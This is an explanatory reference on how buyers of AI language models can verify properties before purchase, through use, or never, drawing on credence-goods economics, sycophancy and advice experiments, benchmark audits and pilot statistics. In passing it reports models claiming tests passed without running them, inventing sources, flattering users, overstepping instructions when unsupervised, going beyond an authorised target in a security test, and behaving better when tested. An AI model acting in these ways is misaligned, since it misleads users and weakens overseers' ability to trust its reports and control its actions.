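# Which properties of an AI model buyers can check before purchase, learn through use, or never learn

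## Search, experience and credence attributes, and what a model disposition is

Economists who study consumer markets classify a product's qualities by when a buyer can find out about them. Buyers can check some qualities before purchase and learn others by using the product, but there are a few they may never learn. This matters because sellers have the most reason to provide a quality when buyers can tell whether it is there. Language models are an unusual case because buyers often most want to know how a model would behave in a situation that has not come up yet.

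### The three classes

The economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities from experience qualities in "Information and Consumer Behavior" (1970). Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restated the distinction with two examples. The style of a dress is a search quality because the shopper can inspect it before she pays. The taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality because she has to buy a can to taste it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, had already added credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after purchase. Whether the crew caught the tuna by methods that spare dolphins is a credence quality because the shopper can't find out by eating it.

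The word "expensive" matters in that definition because a credence quality need not be unknowable. Somebody could find out about the dolphins by putting an observer on the boat, but the shopper won't, because the observer would cost far more than the knowledge is worth to her. If checking becomes cheaper, a quality can stop being a credence quality. *Credence good*, a blog post from The Incidental Economist, mentions "post-experience good" as another name for such a product but describes the term as not very helpful.

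The tuna also shows why the classes apply to attributes and not to whole products. One can has a weight printed on the label (search), a taste (experience) and a fishing history (credence). A car buyer sees the colour in the showroom and learns how comfortable the car is on a few long drives, but may be unable to tell whether a strange noise calls for a new part. *The Effect of Attribute Qualities on Consumer Decision Making* (1991), a marketing study, used the three qualities as a framework for how much information consumers look for and of what type. Economists use "credence goods" as shorthand for products whose important attributes are credence attributes. The shorthand is misleading for a language model, because its price is a search attribute and its usefulness for drafting emails is an experience attribute, even if other attributes are hidden.

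In this reference, the verification cost of a property is the money, time and skill that a particular buyer must spend to establish it. This cost differs a good deal between buyers. A search attribute is a property that a given buyer can check before purchase at an acceptable verification cost. An experience attribute is one that she learns by using the product. A credence attribute is one that she cannot establish even after use, or can establish only at a verification cost above what knowing it is worth.

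Some properties become apparent only after long or very heavy use. These are slow-revealing experience attributes, and they fall between ordinary experience attributes and credence attributes. For example, a garage does a poor repair, and the car runs well for months before it breaks down. During those months, the driver is in the same position as someone dealing with a credence attribute, and she can't tell which of the two she is dealing with.

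### Two meanings of "credence"

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that two separate literatures grew out of Darby and Karni's work and define credence goods differently.

One literature defines credence goods, such as car repairs and medical treatment, as those where the buyer can observe how well off she is after the purchase but does not know what she needed. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey of the field, builds a small model on this definition. A car has either a minor or a major problem, and the garage can provide a cheap repair, which fixes only the minor problem, or an expensive one, which fixes both. In three of the four combinations, the car works afterwards and the driver is content. Only a driver who had the major problem and got the cheap repair finds out that it was the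 wrong one, because the car still won't run. A driver who paid for a new engine when the old one only needed oil has a working car and no complaint. She may not even know whether the garage installed a new engine or just charged her for one.

The other literature is about tuna, organic food and low-emission electricity. A buyer of these products knows what she wants but cannot observe whether she got it, and it makes no difference she could notice when she uses the product.

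The tuna meaning is the one that fits a model's dispositions. A company that buys a coding assistant does not need an expert to tell it that it would rather not have security holes in its software. It knows what it wants and can't see whether it has it. (The mechanic meaning does turn up elsewhere in the same market. A customer may have no idea whether her work needs a developer's largest and dearest model or would go just as well on a small one, and the developer earns more if she guesses high. That is a problem about which model to buy, though, and not about how a given model would behave.)

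How far the economics carries over depends on which meaning is used. A mechanic's customer can detect at least one kind of bad service, because the car doesn't start, but a tuna buyer may get no such signal. Results from the mechanic literature therefore tend to depend on the buyer seeing somewhat more than the buyer of an AI model does.

### What a language model is, and how developers sell it

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the answer is complete. What the function does depends on its weights, which are numbers, many billions of them in the larger models. A developer sets the weights by training, an automatic procedure that adjusts them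 repeatedly, first to make the model better at predicting text and later to make its answers score well on some measure of quality. The developer does not write in each behaviour individually. Because the software usually picks tokens with some randomness, the same question asked twice can get two different answers.

Developers offer models in roughly three ways. Individuals mostly pay a monthly subscription for a chat application. Businesses often pay by the token to use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the developer's computers. Some developers also publish a model's weights for download, often without charge, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model.

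Subscribers and API customers use a model that stays with the developer, who can change it. Developers often replace their models, sometimes without changing the product's name. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep that version for as long as she likes, and can examine it if she has the skill.

This matters for anything a buyer hopes to learn through use. Nelson's shopper expects a second can of the same brand to taste like the first, and she is usually right. A year's experience with one version of a model is weaker evidence about the next, because the developer has trained the model further or trained a new one from scratch. If an attribute takes two years of use to discover and the product lasts only one, buyers learn about it too late to act on it, at least for that version.

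### What a disposition is

A disposition is how a model would behave if a stated condition held, whether or not the condition ever holds. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, a model may be disposed to give dangerous advice in a circumstance that no user has yet brought about.

Stating one takes three parts. Suppose a company uses a model to write software for its website:

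- Trigger (the input or circumstance under which the disposition shows itself): a programmer asks for the code of a login page and says nothing about security.
- Behaviour: the model returns code that pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, which lets an attacker read or alter the database.
- Rate: this happens in 3 of every 1,000 such requests.

The numbers are invented, but the form is general. Without the trigger, the statement becomes a broad claim about the model ("it writes insecure code"), which a single answer can seem to prove or refute. The rate is needed to judge how surprising a bad answer would be, since a model that picks its tokens partly at random will do almost anything once in a long enough run.

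The rate in the example applies only when the trigger occurs. The failure rate, the share of all uses in which the model shows the unwanted behaviour, also depends on how often the trigger occurs. If one request in 200 is for a login page, and the model fails on 3 in 1,000 of those, the failure rate is 1.5 per 100,000 uses. A company that builds only login pages would have a failure rate 200 times as high, even though the model's disposition is the same.

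A model's disposition includes what it would do in conditions that haven't occurred, which its track record doesn't cover. If no one has asked for a login page, we would expect a spotless record whether or not the model has the flaw. Most of the difficulty in classifying dispositions comes from this. The hidden fact about tuna is in the past, and a crew member could in principle be asked about it, whereas the hidden fact about a model may concern something that hasn't happened.

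### A seller who may not know either

The classic theory of credence goods assumes that the seller knows what the buyer needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's mechanic performs a diagnosis and learns what is wrong with the car. The frauds in the theory, such as replacing parts needlessly or padding the bill, are abuses of that knowledge. Dulleck and Kerschbamer list perfect diagnosis among the simplifications that a critic could fairly object to. They also mention that real experts may differ in their ability to diagnose, but they set this aside as less specific to credence goods.

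For language models, the developer's own incomplete knowledge of the product is close to the centre of the problem. An automatic procedure sets the model's billions of weights, and the developer cannot fully read the resulting dispositions off them. To find out what the model does when someone asks for a login page, the developer has to ask it for login pages, much as a buyer would. Developers also have the training data, earlier versions of the model and, for the models they host, some view of how customers use them, so they probably know more than any single buyer about most dispositions. But they may know no more than buyers about a disposition whose trigger nobody has thought to try.

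An honest seller can therefore give a buyer false assurance, so the seller's honesty protects the buyer less than a mechanic's honesty protects a driver. One of the theory's remedies also becomes less effective. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that if the driver can verify which repair the garage performed, and is in effect tied to the garage once it has made its diagnosis, the garage will choose to earn the same margin on the cheap repair as on the expensive one. The mechanic then gains nothing by lying, so he tells the driver what he found. But such pricing can only get a seller to disclose what he already knows. Liability is more promising, because a developer who had to pay for failures would have a reason to look for them. Someone would still have to notice a failure and trace it to the model before anyone could collect.

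### Whether customers can discipline developers

Some people think customers will cancel or switch when a model behaves badly, so developers will compete on safety. Others reply that customers can respond only to behavior they see, so the market rewards models that appear to behave well. Both arguments have older, named versions in the economics of ordinary products.

Nelson, a fair representative of the optimists, wrote that buyers' main control over an experience quality is whether they buy the brand again. He argued that this is enough to keep a seller truthful if buyers' belief in the claim brings no extra profit from first-time sales, or if the producer could make the claim true at no cost. "Pepto-Bismol is a remedy for upset stomachs" meets this test, since a firm that attracts people with stomach aches does best by selling them something that helps. The claim that Pepto-Bismol is the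 *most soothing* remedy carries no information, because the makers of the least soothing remedy would have reason to say the same. By the same reasoning, the prospect of repeat purchases can keep sellers truthful about whether a model writes working code, but it does much less for the claim that a model is the safest available.

Nelson also argued that heavy advertising is itself a sign of a good buy, partly because firms whose customers buy again gain the most from having shoppers remember their names. This argument, too, depends on repeat purchases, and buyers decide whether to buy again based only on what they have noticed.

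The sceptics can point to the driver with the unnecessary new engine. She has nothing to punish, and may well recommend the garage. They can also point to what competition does when quality is hard to see. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, gives a case with round numbers. Buyers have a big problem or a small one with equal probability, and a cure is worth 10 to them. The expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and cures both problems, and the cheap one costs 2 and cures only the small problem. A buyer who stays away gets 1.6. If buyers can neither verify the treatment nor hold the seller to account, a self-interested seller always provides the cheap treatment and charges the higher of his two posted prices. Buyers expect this, so a visit is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to them before they pay. Competing sellers who can post only whole-number prices end up at 3, which leaves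 the buyer 2 and the seller 1. Honest treatment would have cost 4 on average and cured everyone, for a total gain of 6 instead of 3. Competition has done its work on the price, and half the value of the market is still missing. (Erlei's own subject, like that of much work on AI and credence goods, is language models acting as the experts or traders in such markets, which is another question from what a buyer can learn about the model she buys.)

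That theory assumes selfish sellers and a single round. In experiments, results seem to differ between experience goods and credence goods. Dulleck and colleagues cite Huck, Lünser and Tyran, who found that trade in experience goods became more efficient when sellers could build a reputation, and more efficient still when they had to compete. Dulleck and colleagues' own experiment put 936 participants in a market for credence goods like a mechanic's repairs and tested all 16 combinations of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. Liability made a crucial difference, while reputation had little influence. Competition lowered prices and brought the most trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often provided too low a quality.

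On its face this favours the sceptics where a disposition is a credence attribute, and the optimists where it is an experience attribute. But the findings apply only loosely to models. Buyers in the 2011 experiment knew only how a seller had treated them, while people who use the same model compare notes in public, and their combined experience is far larger than any one buyer's. Huck and his co-authors found that letting buyers see a seller's whole history, rather than just their own dealings with him, made no difference, but their buyers could judge each purchase afterwards. Also, a mechanic can cheat one driver and serve the next one well, whereas a developer generally sends the same weights to many customers, so one user's discovery is useful to all of them. On the other hand, reputation did little in the 2011 experiment even though a badly treated buyer could see that she had earned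 nothing, and many buyers of models would see less than she did.

The argument over market pressure therefore depends largely on how hidden dispositions are classified. If they are experience attributes that take a long time to show, customers will eventually have something to punish, though a penalty that arrives years late may have little influence on a developer today. Customers may never have anything to punish if the dispositions are true credence attributes. The login page could turn out to be an example of either. An attacker might expose the flaw next month, and the company might switch models the same week. Or the passwords might leak without anyone ever working out which line of code let the attacker in, or that a model wrote it.

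## State the property exactly and name the buyer

Classifying a property starts with writing down a specific behaviour and naming a buyer. The question "Is honesty a credence attribute?" has no answer as it stands, because people call a model honest for many separate behaviours. A schoolchild with a search engine could check some of these, but even a team of specialists couldn't check others. Whether a check is worth the trouble also depends on the buyer, since an error that wastes a student's evening could lead to a lawsuit against a bank.

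### A behaviour instead of a virtue

Here are four behaviours that someone might have in mind when she calls a model dishonest:

- A user asks for a source, and the model cites an article that doesn't exist.
- A programmer asks the model to fix a bug and test the fix. The model reports that the tests passed, but it never ran them.
- A user describes a quarrel in which most people would think her wrong, and the model tells her she was right.
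- A user asks why the model recommended one product over another, and its explanation has nothing to do with what produced the recommendation.

Anyone can look up the article in a few minutes. A programmer who knows where to look can spot the missing tests in the log of commands. The quarrel has no fact to look up, and finding out what most people would think takes a survey. Even the developer may be unable to detect the false explanation, because they can't simply read the model's reasons off its weights. "Honesty" would therefore fall into several classes. Using one word for all these behaviours may also lead people to infer one from another, such as by trusting a model about the quarrel because it never invents a source.

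Small differences in wording can matter too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier research defined sycophancy, or flattery, as agreeing with what a user explicitly claims. Suppose a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the model assures her that she didn't. By the older definition, this is the opposite of sycophancy because the model disagreed with her claim, even though it told her what she hoped to hear. Cheng and colleagues instead measure how often a model endorses the user's actions, so they would count the same answer as sycophantic.

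A property can be too precise. "Invents a source when someone asks about the 1987 fisheries treaty" is easy to test, but a buyer learns almost nothing from the result. The trigger should be about as wide as the use she has in mind.

### The verification-cost rule

A property is a search attribute for a buyer if checking it before purchase costs her less than the loss she can expect the check to save her. In symbols, she should check if

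C < q × n × r × h

where C is her verification cost, q is the chance, as she sees it, that the model has the flaw, n is how often the trigger will occur while she uses the model, r is the share of those occasions on which a flawed model fails, and h is what an average failure costs her. The right-hand side assumes that the check is close to conclusive and that she could get a sound model for the same price. If she would buy the same model whatever the result, the check saves her nothing.

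Suppose every buyer thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that the model on offer invents a source 2% of the time it is asked for one, and a 3 in 4 chance that it almost never does. A test of 300 requests would almost certainly expose the first kind of model. Looking up each source takes about four minutes, so the test takes 20 hours. The other figures below are made up but meant to be plausible for one year's use.

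| Buyer | Requests for a source | Loss per invented source | Expected loss the check saves | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 100 | $15 | $7.50 | $400 |
| 50-person firm | 5,000 | $50 | $1,250 | $2,000 |
| Bank | 1,000,000 | $50 | $250,000 | $60,000 |
| Public evaluator, for 10 million consumers | 1,000,000,000 | $15 | $75,000,000 | $200,000 |

The consumer can expect half an invented source a year (100 × 0.02 × 1/4), at $15 each, so the check isn't worth 20 hours of their time. The check is clearly worthwhile for the bank, even though its lawyers and risk officers make it much more expensive. The answer is less clear for the firm, which can expect 25 invented sources, so the check would pay for itself if each one cost more than $80. An invented source would cost far more than that at a firm that writes expert reports for court cases, and far less at one that uses the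 model to think up slogans.

The public evaluator, such as a government institute that tests models, is a buyer only in a loose sense, because it wants to prevent other people's losses. It can do this only if people act on its results. If one consumer in 100 does, the saving drops to $750,000, which is still well above the cost.

Much of the difference between these buyers comes from size. A large buyer doesn't need many more test questions than a small one, but her losses grow with every request. The flaw therefore tends to be a search attribute for large buyers but not for small ones. If the evaluator publishes its findings and the consumer can read them in ten minutes, her verification cost falls from $400 to about $3, less than the $7.50 at stake. This only works if she finds, understands and believes the report.

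The rule also depends on what the buyer believes beforehand. If the bank thought the chance of a flawed model was 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 4, it would expect the check to save only $10,000 and would skip it. A confident sales pitch can lower the bank's estimate like this without changing the model.

A property that fails the rule isn't always a credence attribute, because a consumer may still learn it through use with little extra effort. If she reads her sources anyway, she will find the invented one. If she just pastes them into an essay, she probably won't. Looking up all 100 would take her nearly seven hours, which is again far more than the knowledge is worth, so for her the property is a credence attribute.

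### Eight properties and four buyers

Some of this sorting is fairly uncontroversial. In *AI as a Credence Good*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) treat price, interface and speed as things a user can usually see, and reliability as something she often sees only imperfectly even after use. The table below applies the rule in more detail. Most of its cells are judgements about how much money or effort it takes to learn about a property, and a buyer with unusual stakes or skills would fill in some differently.

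| Property | Consumer | 50-person firm | Bank | Public evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price: the bill for the expected use | Search: the monthly fee is on the website | Experience: the bill depends on how much staff use it, which the first months show | Search: the contract sets a price for a known volume | Search: developers publish their prices |
| Speed: seconds to a finished answer | Search: a short trial shows it | Search: an afternoon's trial is enough | Search: engineers can time it under heavy load | Search: a script can time thousands of answers |
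| Accuracy: share of right answers on the buyer's own tasks | Experience for recipes, credence for medical questions | Experience: staff know the work and correct mistakes | Search: it can rerun old cases with known outcomes | Credence: it doesn't have the buyer's tasks or files |
| Fabricated citations: cites a source that doesn't exist | Credence, unless she reads her sources anyway | Experience: a colleague or client follows up some of them | Search: the test costs less than the errors | Search: one test serves millions of users |
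| Flattery: endorses a user's bad plan or bad conduct | Credence: the answer pleases her, and she has nothing to compare it with | Slow-revealing experience: the plan fails months later | Search: testers can submit plans that have already failed | Search: testers can compare answers with a panel of people |
| Insecure code: leaves a security hole when nobody mentions security | Credence: she can't read the code or trace a later break-in | Slow-revealing experience: an outside review or an attack may expose it | Search: its security team can inspect a sample | Search for known kinds of hole |
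| Data handling: the developer keeps or reuses what the buyer types, against its promise | Credence: she can't see the developer's computers | Credence: it is too small to demand an inspection | Search if it can insist on an audit, otherwise credence | Credence, unless the law lets it inspect |
| Conduct when unsupervised: the model oversteps its instructions when nobody is watching | Credence: she sees the result and not the steps | Credence: nobody has time to read the logs | Slow-revealing experience: staff read some of the logs | Credence in part: a test is itself a kind of watching |

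Nearly all buyers find price and speed easy to judge, and data handling and unsupervised conduct hard to judge. Their ability to judge the four properties in between varies most, and people are usually arguing about those four when they ask whether "AI quality" is hidden.

Verification cost depends on access as well as skill. In the accuracy row, the evaluator probably has the best specialists of the four, but it is the worst placed to judge how well a model would do a particular firm's bookkeeping because it has never seen the books.

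Data handling differs from the other rows because it depends on what the developer does rather than how the model behaves. A buyer who downloads the weights and runs the model on her own machines knows immediately how her data is handled, since nothing she types has to be sent to the developer. Having the weights also makes it easier to estimate very rare failures.

### Whether use teaches

Several cells in the table are based on the assumption that a buyer who uses a model for long enough will learn what it is like. The experiments give some reason for caution about that assumption.

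Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, paid 1,263 people in the United States to estimate how many dots were in an image. Each image had between 942 and 3,084 dots, and participants had 60 seconds, too little time to count them. In each of 16 rounds, participants saw a new image, made a guess, saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again. They earned more money the closer each guess was to the true number. The algorithm's estimate was always too low, because it counted the dots in a few patches near the edges, where they were sparse, and scaled up the count.

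One group received no explanation of the algorithm and never learned the right answer. In all 16 rounds, this group's second guesses were on average closer to the algorithm's estimate than their first guesses. Even people whose first guess lay between the estimate and the truth moved towards the estimate, and so away from the truth. Biermann and colleagues concluded that people treated the advice as a credence good, since repeated use had not taught them how bad it was.

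An obvious objection is that bad advice can still be better than one's own guess. The first image had roughly 1,600 dots, the algorithm's estimate was about 600, and a typical first guess was about 400 (converted from the logarithms in the paper), so moving from 400 to 600 improves the guess. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) report in *Advised by an Algorithm*, a later version of the paper with 1,565 participants, that the algorithm beat the average participant in this group in 14 of the 16 rounds. They now put little weight on the credence reading because they think such results depend heavily on the task and the setting, and that concession seems right.

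The comparison between groups is more useful. People who learned the true number after every round guessed better. People who got an explanation of the algorithm followed it less but did not guess any better, and may have done worse. In a further group, which got both, half of the images had evenly spread dots, for which the algorithm's method works well. These participants followed the advice more closely on those images than on the others. The algorithm's advice looks more like an experience attribute for someone who finds out the right answer, and more like a credence attribute for someone who never does. (Even here the learning may have been about dots. In the 2022 version, Biermann and colleagues suspected that feedback helped mainly because the last true number is a good starting point for the next guess.)

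Feedback doesn't always fix the problem either. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) sold participants advice on stock forecasts from algorithms, financial experts and peers. Participants bid most for the algorithm's advice, although it was no better than the rest. They kept overpaying even after repeated, detailed feedback on how good the advice was and what they had gained from it.

People who use a language model may not suspect that it has made a mistake. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars by working out which had more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On the first four pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 92% and 95%, but the language-model users took about half the time. The fifth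 pair included a Toyota for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task called for seats down. On that pair, 93% of the search-engine users chose correctly, compared with 47% of the language-model users.

Yet the two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, and the language-model users enjoyed the experience more (4.4 out of 5 against 3.1). Nobody who got a wrong answer asked again about that car. They could have checked the answer in a minute or two, but nothing prompted them to.

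In a second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, Spatharioti and colleagues marked in red the figures the model had given a low probability. On the difficult pair, 26% of people chose correctly without the marking and 53% with it, or 58% when the tool also showed high-probability figures in green. Many of those who saw the red asked again, so a simple change to the display made possible errors easier to notice.

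These models are long out of date, and a current one may well get the Toyota right. Five tasks is also very little time to learn anything. But the result is about what people do with a wrong answer that looks right, and it isn't obvious why a more fluent model would make them more suspicious.

Buyers may learn the wrong lesson about flattery from using a model. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other members vote on who was to blame. Members had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models on average told 51% of them that they weren't. The team then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own over eight rounds of chat with a model that the team had set either to flatter them or not to.

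Participants who talked to the flattering model were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. In both experiments, participants rated the flattering answers 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

So "agrees with me" is an experience attribute that users like, but a user may not notice "agrees with me when I am wrong" in the same conversation. A developer that tracks ratings and repeat business would see only that users like the product. However, Cheng and colleagues asked their questions immediately after the reading or the chat and recorded what people intended to do, so their results don't show whether a user would come to dislike the model once her friend stopped calling. Users can sometimes spot flattery when it is heavy enough, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025.

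### When only some buyers can read the certificate

If use doesn't teach, an honest developer could pay someone trustworthy to certify that its model is better. Zhang and colleagues built a mathematical model of that market. Two firms compete, and each chooses whether to sell a worse or a better AI model. The better one makes fewer errors, which is worth v to every user, but it is slower, which costs every user ℓ. It also costs its maker an extra c per user. The maker can have it certified, and the certificate is always truthful, but only a share λ of users can understand it. Everyone notices the delay. The average user therefore sees an advantage of

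λv − ℓ

although the real advantage is v − ℓ. Users also differ in which firm's product suits them for other reasons, such as a familiar interface, and a number t measures how strongly they feel about that. Given all this, Zhang and colleagues show that the better model's share of the market is

1/2 + (λv − ℓ − c) / 6t

Let v = 10, ℓ = 2, c = 1 and t = 10, and let 10% of users understand the certificate. The better model is really worth 8 more to each user, but its perceived advantage is 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, so users on average think it slightly worse. The firms end up charging 10.33 for the better model and 10.67 for the worse one. Even at the lower price, the better model gets only 47% of the market. About 92% of the users who understand the certificate choose it, compared with 42% of the rest.

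The firm with the better model earns 4.36 before development costs, counting the whole market as one user. It would have earned 5 by selling the worse model, as its rival does. So it wouldn't build the better model even if development were free, and users who would each have gained 8 from it never get it. In this example, building the better model could pay only if more than 30% of users understood the certificate. A liability rule could also make it pay, without more users understanding the certificate, if the worse model then cost its seller over 2 more per user in expected claims.

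The model has only two firms, they compete once, and nobody learns anything. A user who buys the better product gets the full benefit of 10 and never tells anyone. Zhang and colleagues defend the single period by arguing that repeated use doesn't help people who can't diagnose errors. That may be true of some properties, but the model assumes it, and it is the point in dispute. The model shows what would happen to competition if reliability stayed hidden, but gives no evidence that it does. Its users who can't read the certificate also infer nothing from a firm's failure to get one, whereas a real buyer might be suspicious of that firm.

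The share λ is still useful because it is easy to mistake an expert's abilities for everyone's. A security researcher who finds a flaw in an afternoon has shown only that it is a search attribute for security researchers. The developer loses sales only if people choosing a model hear about the flaw, understand it and would switch because of it.

The same mistake can happen inside a single organisation. Zhang and colleagues note that the buyer, the user and whoever bears the harm are often different people. A bank may employ excellent security engineers but let a manager choose a coding assistant without consulting them. The manager is then the buyer to name, and her verification cost includes having the engineers review the code before she signs.

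## Check what can be checked before adoption

Once a buyer has written down the property and knows what an error would cost her, she should begin with the cheapest checks and stop when the next one would cost more than it could save. For most buyers, the order is price and terms, public benchmarks, the developer's system card, independent evaluations, a test on the buyer's own tasks, and a pilot. Even a buyer who does all six can't be sure that the service she pays for is the one she tested.

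### Price and terms

Buyers can check a model's price in a minute. When OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noted that it would cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. At those prices, a 2,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs 4.5 cents.

Models with the same token prices can produce different bills, because they use different numbers of tokens for the same job. A single model's token use also varies with its settings. The ARC Prize Foundation tests models on small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that a full run on its standard set-up cost $26,098 at maximum reasoning effort and scored 62.7%. At low effort, which sounds cheaper, the run cost 46% more ($38,166)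 and scored 17.5%. A buyer who wants to know her bill has to run some of her own work through the model.

The contract is also worth an hour's reading. It may cover what the provider does with the buyer's data, whether she can stay on a fixed version of the model, and how much notice she gets before the provider retires it. But a contractual right isn't worth much if she can't tell when the provider has violated it.

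### Public benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring the answers. Scores are free to read, and a large gap between two models usually reflects a real difference in ability, at least on tasks like those in the set. A small gap is much weaker evidence, and the tests themselves can contain errors.

SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of how well models write software. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real issue in an open-source Python project. The model changes the project's code and passes if the new code passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI chose the problems in 2024 after having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidates. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six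 engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, not counting any flaws in the 362 problems they didn't audit.

Most of the flaws were tests that rejected correct answers. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a fix that used any other name failed. In another, the tests covered three bugs, but the description covered only one.

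OpenAI also found that the models' training data included some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to find out what they had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

The bad tests lower scores and the remembered answers raise them, so a buyer can't tell whether a score is too high or too low. OpenAI competes on this benchmark and isn't a neutral judge, but its complaint also casts doubt on its own scores. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

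A score can also depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize published two sets of results for Astra on the same day:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

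The Standard set-up is the same for every developer's models, and it carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard set-up at maximum effort.

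Both numbers are real, but they are useful for different decisions. A buyer comparing developers wants the Standard figure, because it holds the set-up constant. If she has already chosen OpenAI and her software will use those features, the other figure is closer to what she'll get, at least on puzzle games.

Readers easily confuse the two. The technology site TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard set-up, where Astra's best was 62.7%. OpenAI had raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

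### System cards and independent evaluations

A system card is a developer's description of a new model and the tests the developer ran on it, often including tests for unwanted behaviour. It is free, though a long one takes an afternoon and some technical knowledge to read. For many dispositions, it is the only evidence a buyer will find before purchase. It also records the developer's claims, which may matter if there is a dispute.

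But the developer chooses the tests and decides how to describe the results. At Astra's launch, for example, OpenAI said it had built a new test informed by an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. The new test checked whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and Astra 0%.

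That is useful evidence, and a buyer who plans to let a model work unattended should want it. She should also want to know how many cases there were, since none out of 20 is much weaker evidence than none out of 2,000. The 48% was for Sol without the safeguards that paying customers get, so it doesn't describe the product that Sol's customers were using. And a test that a developer designs after one accident mostly measures whether that kind of accident would happen again. (A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is in a test.)

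Independent evaluators avoid one of these problems, the seller's incentive to flatter the model. ARC Prize had no obvious reason to flatter Astra, and it published the lower score next to the higher one. But an evaluator usually depends on the developer for early access and can cover only a few behaviours. Its report also describes only one version of the model in one set-up. Reading the report takes a buyer little more effort than reading a system card, but she should check that it covers the version on sale.

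### A test on the buyer's own tasks

These checks can't show how well a model will handle the firm's own invoices. For that, the firm needs a test set, such as 200 old cases with known outcomes. If a person takes five minutes to mark each answer, marking will take about 17 hours per model. The answers to private cases are also unlikely to be in any model's training data, provided nobody has posted them online.

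A firm that writes its own test in a week should expect some bad questions, since SWE-bench Verified had three expert reviewers for every problem and still ended up with dozens of bad ones. When a model appears to fail a question, it's worth checking whether the question itself is wrong. Old cases can also mislead, because people tend to choose tidy ones.

### What a pilot can settle

In a pilot, staff use the model on live work for a few weeks. This shows the firm things that a test set can't, such as whether people choose to use the model and how much it costs each month. Employees may miss wrong answers, as participants in Spatharioti and colleagues' car experiment did, so someone has to check a random sample of the answers rather than rely on complaints to count the errors.

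The number of answers to check depends on how small a difference the buyer cares about. Suppose one model gets 5% of tasks wrong and another gets 4% wrong. The buyer wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference when the models are equally good (the 5% level). If each model gets its own random tasks, the number needed per model is roughly

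n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The first bracket comes from the 5% level and the 80% power, and squares to about 7.85. The second is 0.0475 + 0.0384 = 0.0859, and the squared difference is 0.0001. This gives about 6,700 tasks per model. Marking 13,400 answers at five minutes each takes around 1,100 hours.

The squared difference at the bottom does most of the damage. Halving the gap between the models roughly quadruples the number of tasks.

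| Error rates to tell apart | Tasks per model |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 70 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 5% and 4% | 6,700 |
| 5% and 4.5% | 28,400 |

A pilot of 200 tasks per model can distinguish a 5% error rate from one of about 13%, so it will usually reveal a model that is clearly unfit for the job. If a model makes 10 errors in 200 tasks, its true error rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 2.5% to 9%. The pilot often fails to show that a model with a 4% error rate is better than one with a 5% rate, because the worse model would make fewer errors in about 27% of such pilots and the two would tie in another 9%. Behaviour that occurs once in several thousand uses will probably not appear in the pilot.

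The buyer can save some effort by giving both models the same tasks, because only the tasks that one model gets right and the other gets wrong show which is better. If the models tend to fail on the same tasks, so that both fail on 3.5% of them, about 1,600 tasks are enough. If their errors are unrelated, using the same tasks hardly helps.

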